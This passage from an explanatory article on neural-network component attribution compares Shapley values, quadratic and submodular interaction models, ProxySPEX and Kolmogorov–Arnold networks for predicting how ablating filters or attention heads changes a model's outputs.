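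- They keep a confidence interval for each filter's value. To find the 100 most important filters, they continue sampling only those that could still fall on either side of the cut-off.

They tested the second shortcut on SqueezeNet, a network with 2,976 filters. Ordinary sampling took about 100,000 samples per filter, while most filters needed fewer than 10,000 with the shortcut. The values from the two methods had a rank correlation of 0.988. The shortcut still requires up to about 30 million samples in total, although many of them need no computation when the first shortcut is also used. COAR used 50,000 runs for a network with a similar number of filters, but the comparison is loose because the methods estimate different quantities to different precision. *Shapley Neuron Values for Continual Learning* (2026) uses the same kind of selective sampling and still describes exact computation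 as "prohibitively expensive".

Removing the ten filters with the highest Shapley values reduced Inception-v3's accuracy from 74% to 38%, and removing the top 20 reduced it to 8%. Removing 20 random filters made no difference. Ghorbani and Zou also ranked filters by their importance for recognizing a single class. For each of four classes, removing the filters with the highest Shapley values did more damage than removing those with the largest leave-one-out effects. For carousels, removing the 20 filters with the highest Shapley values reduced accuracy to 8%, while removing the top 20 from a gradient-based ranking reduced it to 40%.

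These tests show that Shapley values can be used to find small sets of filters that the frozen network depends on. They do not test whether adding the values accurately predicts the effect of removing other sets. A filter with a low value may still be unsafe to remove along with similar filters. If ten filters do the same job, each gets a tenth of the credit, but removing all ten does the full damage. This redundancy may explain why a SqueezeNet trained with dropout had values closer to zero and tolerated losing almost half of its filters.

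### Adding interactions between pairs

A quadratic model adds a term for each pair of components:

predicted output = b + Σ wᵢzᵢ + Σ wᵢⱼzᵢzⱼ

It fits the redundant pair exactly, with w₁ = w₂ = 1 and w₁₂ = −1. The name movers of GPT-2 Small and the backup heads that take over from them are a real example of such an interaction, as *attributing to interactions with gcpd and gwpd* points out.

A quadratic model is hard to fit because it has a term for each pair of components. ResNet-18 has 2.7 million pairs of filters, far more than the 50,000 runs that COAR used, so fitting the model requires extra assumptions or a careful choice of subsets. *Better Counterfactual Model Reasoning with Submodular Quadratic Component Models* (2024) chooses the subsets actively instead of at random. It reports higher accuracy than a linear model from fewer samples, even at large scale.

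In a quadratic model, a component's effect depends on which other components are present, so it has no single fixed score. The effect of keeping component i is wᵢ plus the sum of wᵢⱼzⱼ over the other components j. For the first component of the redundant pair, this is 1 − z₂, which is 0 when the second component is present and 1 when it is missing.

The same paper proposes requiring the model to be submodular, meaning that a component never adds more when more of the others are present. In a quadratic model, this rules out positive pair terms. The restriction can make the best set of a given size easier to find. It suits redundant components, but not components that depend on each other, such as an induction head and its previous-token head, whose pair term should be positive.

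### Finding a few important interactions

ProxySPEX also models interactions among three or more components, on the assumption that only a few interactions matter. Butler and colleagues record the network's outputs for random subsets of components. They then fit gradient boosted trees, a series of small decision trees in which each corrects the errors of the ones before it. A tree that splits on whether head 5 is present and then on whether head 9 is present can represent their interaction. An exact formula converts the trees into a sum of terms, one for each component or group of components, and the method keeps only the largest terms.

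Trees work well if the components in an important interaction also have important effects alone or in smaller groups. The redundant pair has this structure, since each component has an effect on average. In "exclusive or", neither does, so splitting on either one first does not improve the tree's predictions. In simulations, Butler and colleagues confirmed that trees do worse when interactions lack this structure.

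They applied the method to attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using 231 multiple-choice questions about US history. They studied the heads in groups of three layers, with 96 heads per group, at the start, middle and end of the model. For each group, they zeroed 5,000 random subsets of heads and measured accuracy on 120 of the questions. Each subset took about 1.7 seconds on one GPU, so each group took around two and a half hours.

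They then used the fitted model to choose which heads to keep, and tested the pruned language model on the other 111 questions. In every group and at every level of pruning, pruning with ProxySPEX preserved more accuracy than pruning with a linear regression or the best of 5,000 random choices. This consistency is encouraging, but with only 111 questions, an accuracy of around 70% has a standard error of about 4 percentage points. The experiment also measured only the accuracy of the pruned model, not how well ProxySPEX predicted the output for arbitrary subsets of heads. Butler and colleagues measured prediction in other experiments and found that ProxySPEX did 15% to 25% better than linear regression, but those experiments masked words, sentences and image patches instead of components.

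Interactions accounted for much more of the fitted model in the last layers than in the first, especially interactions between heads in the same layer. The ablation method may have created some of these same-layer interactions. When heads were missing from a layer, Butler and colleagues scaled up the combined output of the remaining heads to compensate, doubling it if half were missing. Removing one head therefore changed the contribution of every other head in its layer. They scaled the output in all three groups, though, so the scaling alone would not explain the increase with depth.

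Scaling the method up to COAR's networks would be hard. In their other experiments, Butler and colleagues use up to 8n log₂ n subsets for n components, and the 5,000 subsets for 96 heads are close to this limit. The same rule would require about 2.6 million subsets for the filters of ResNet-50, while COAR used 100,000.

### Replacing the linear model with a Kolmogorov–Arnold network

Researchers at Mila, an AI institute in Montreal, replace COAR's linear model with a Kolmogorov–Arnold network, which learns a curve for each connection instead of a single weight and adds up the results. It can represent the redundant pair by adding z₁ and z₂, then applying a curve that maps 0 to 0 and both 1 and 2 to 1.

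The researchers then approximate the learned curves with ordinary formulas and calculate mixed partial derivatives, which measure how the effect of one component changes with another. The exact formula for the redundant pair, z₁ + z₂ − z₁z₂, has a mixed derivative of −1, the same as the pair term in the quadratic model. In preliminary tests on image classifiers, the approach predicted the effects of ablation more accurately than linear attribution did.

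These derivatives are meaningful only if the data include partial ablations. The formulas z₁z₂ and z₁²z₂ give the same output whenever each component is fully present or fully absent, but their mixed derivatives are 1 and 2z₁. If every run either keeps a component or zeroes it, both formulas fit the data equally well, and the measured interaction depends on which curves the fitted network learns.
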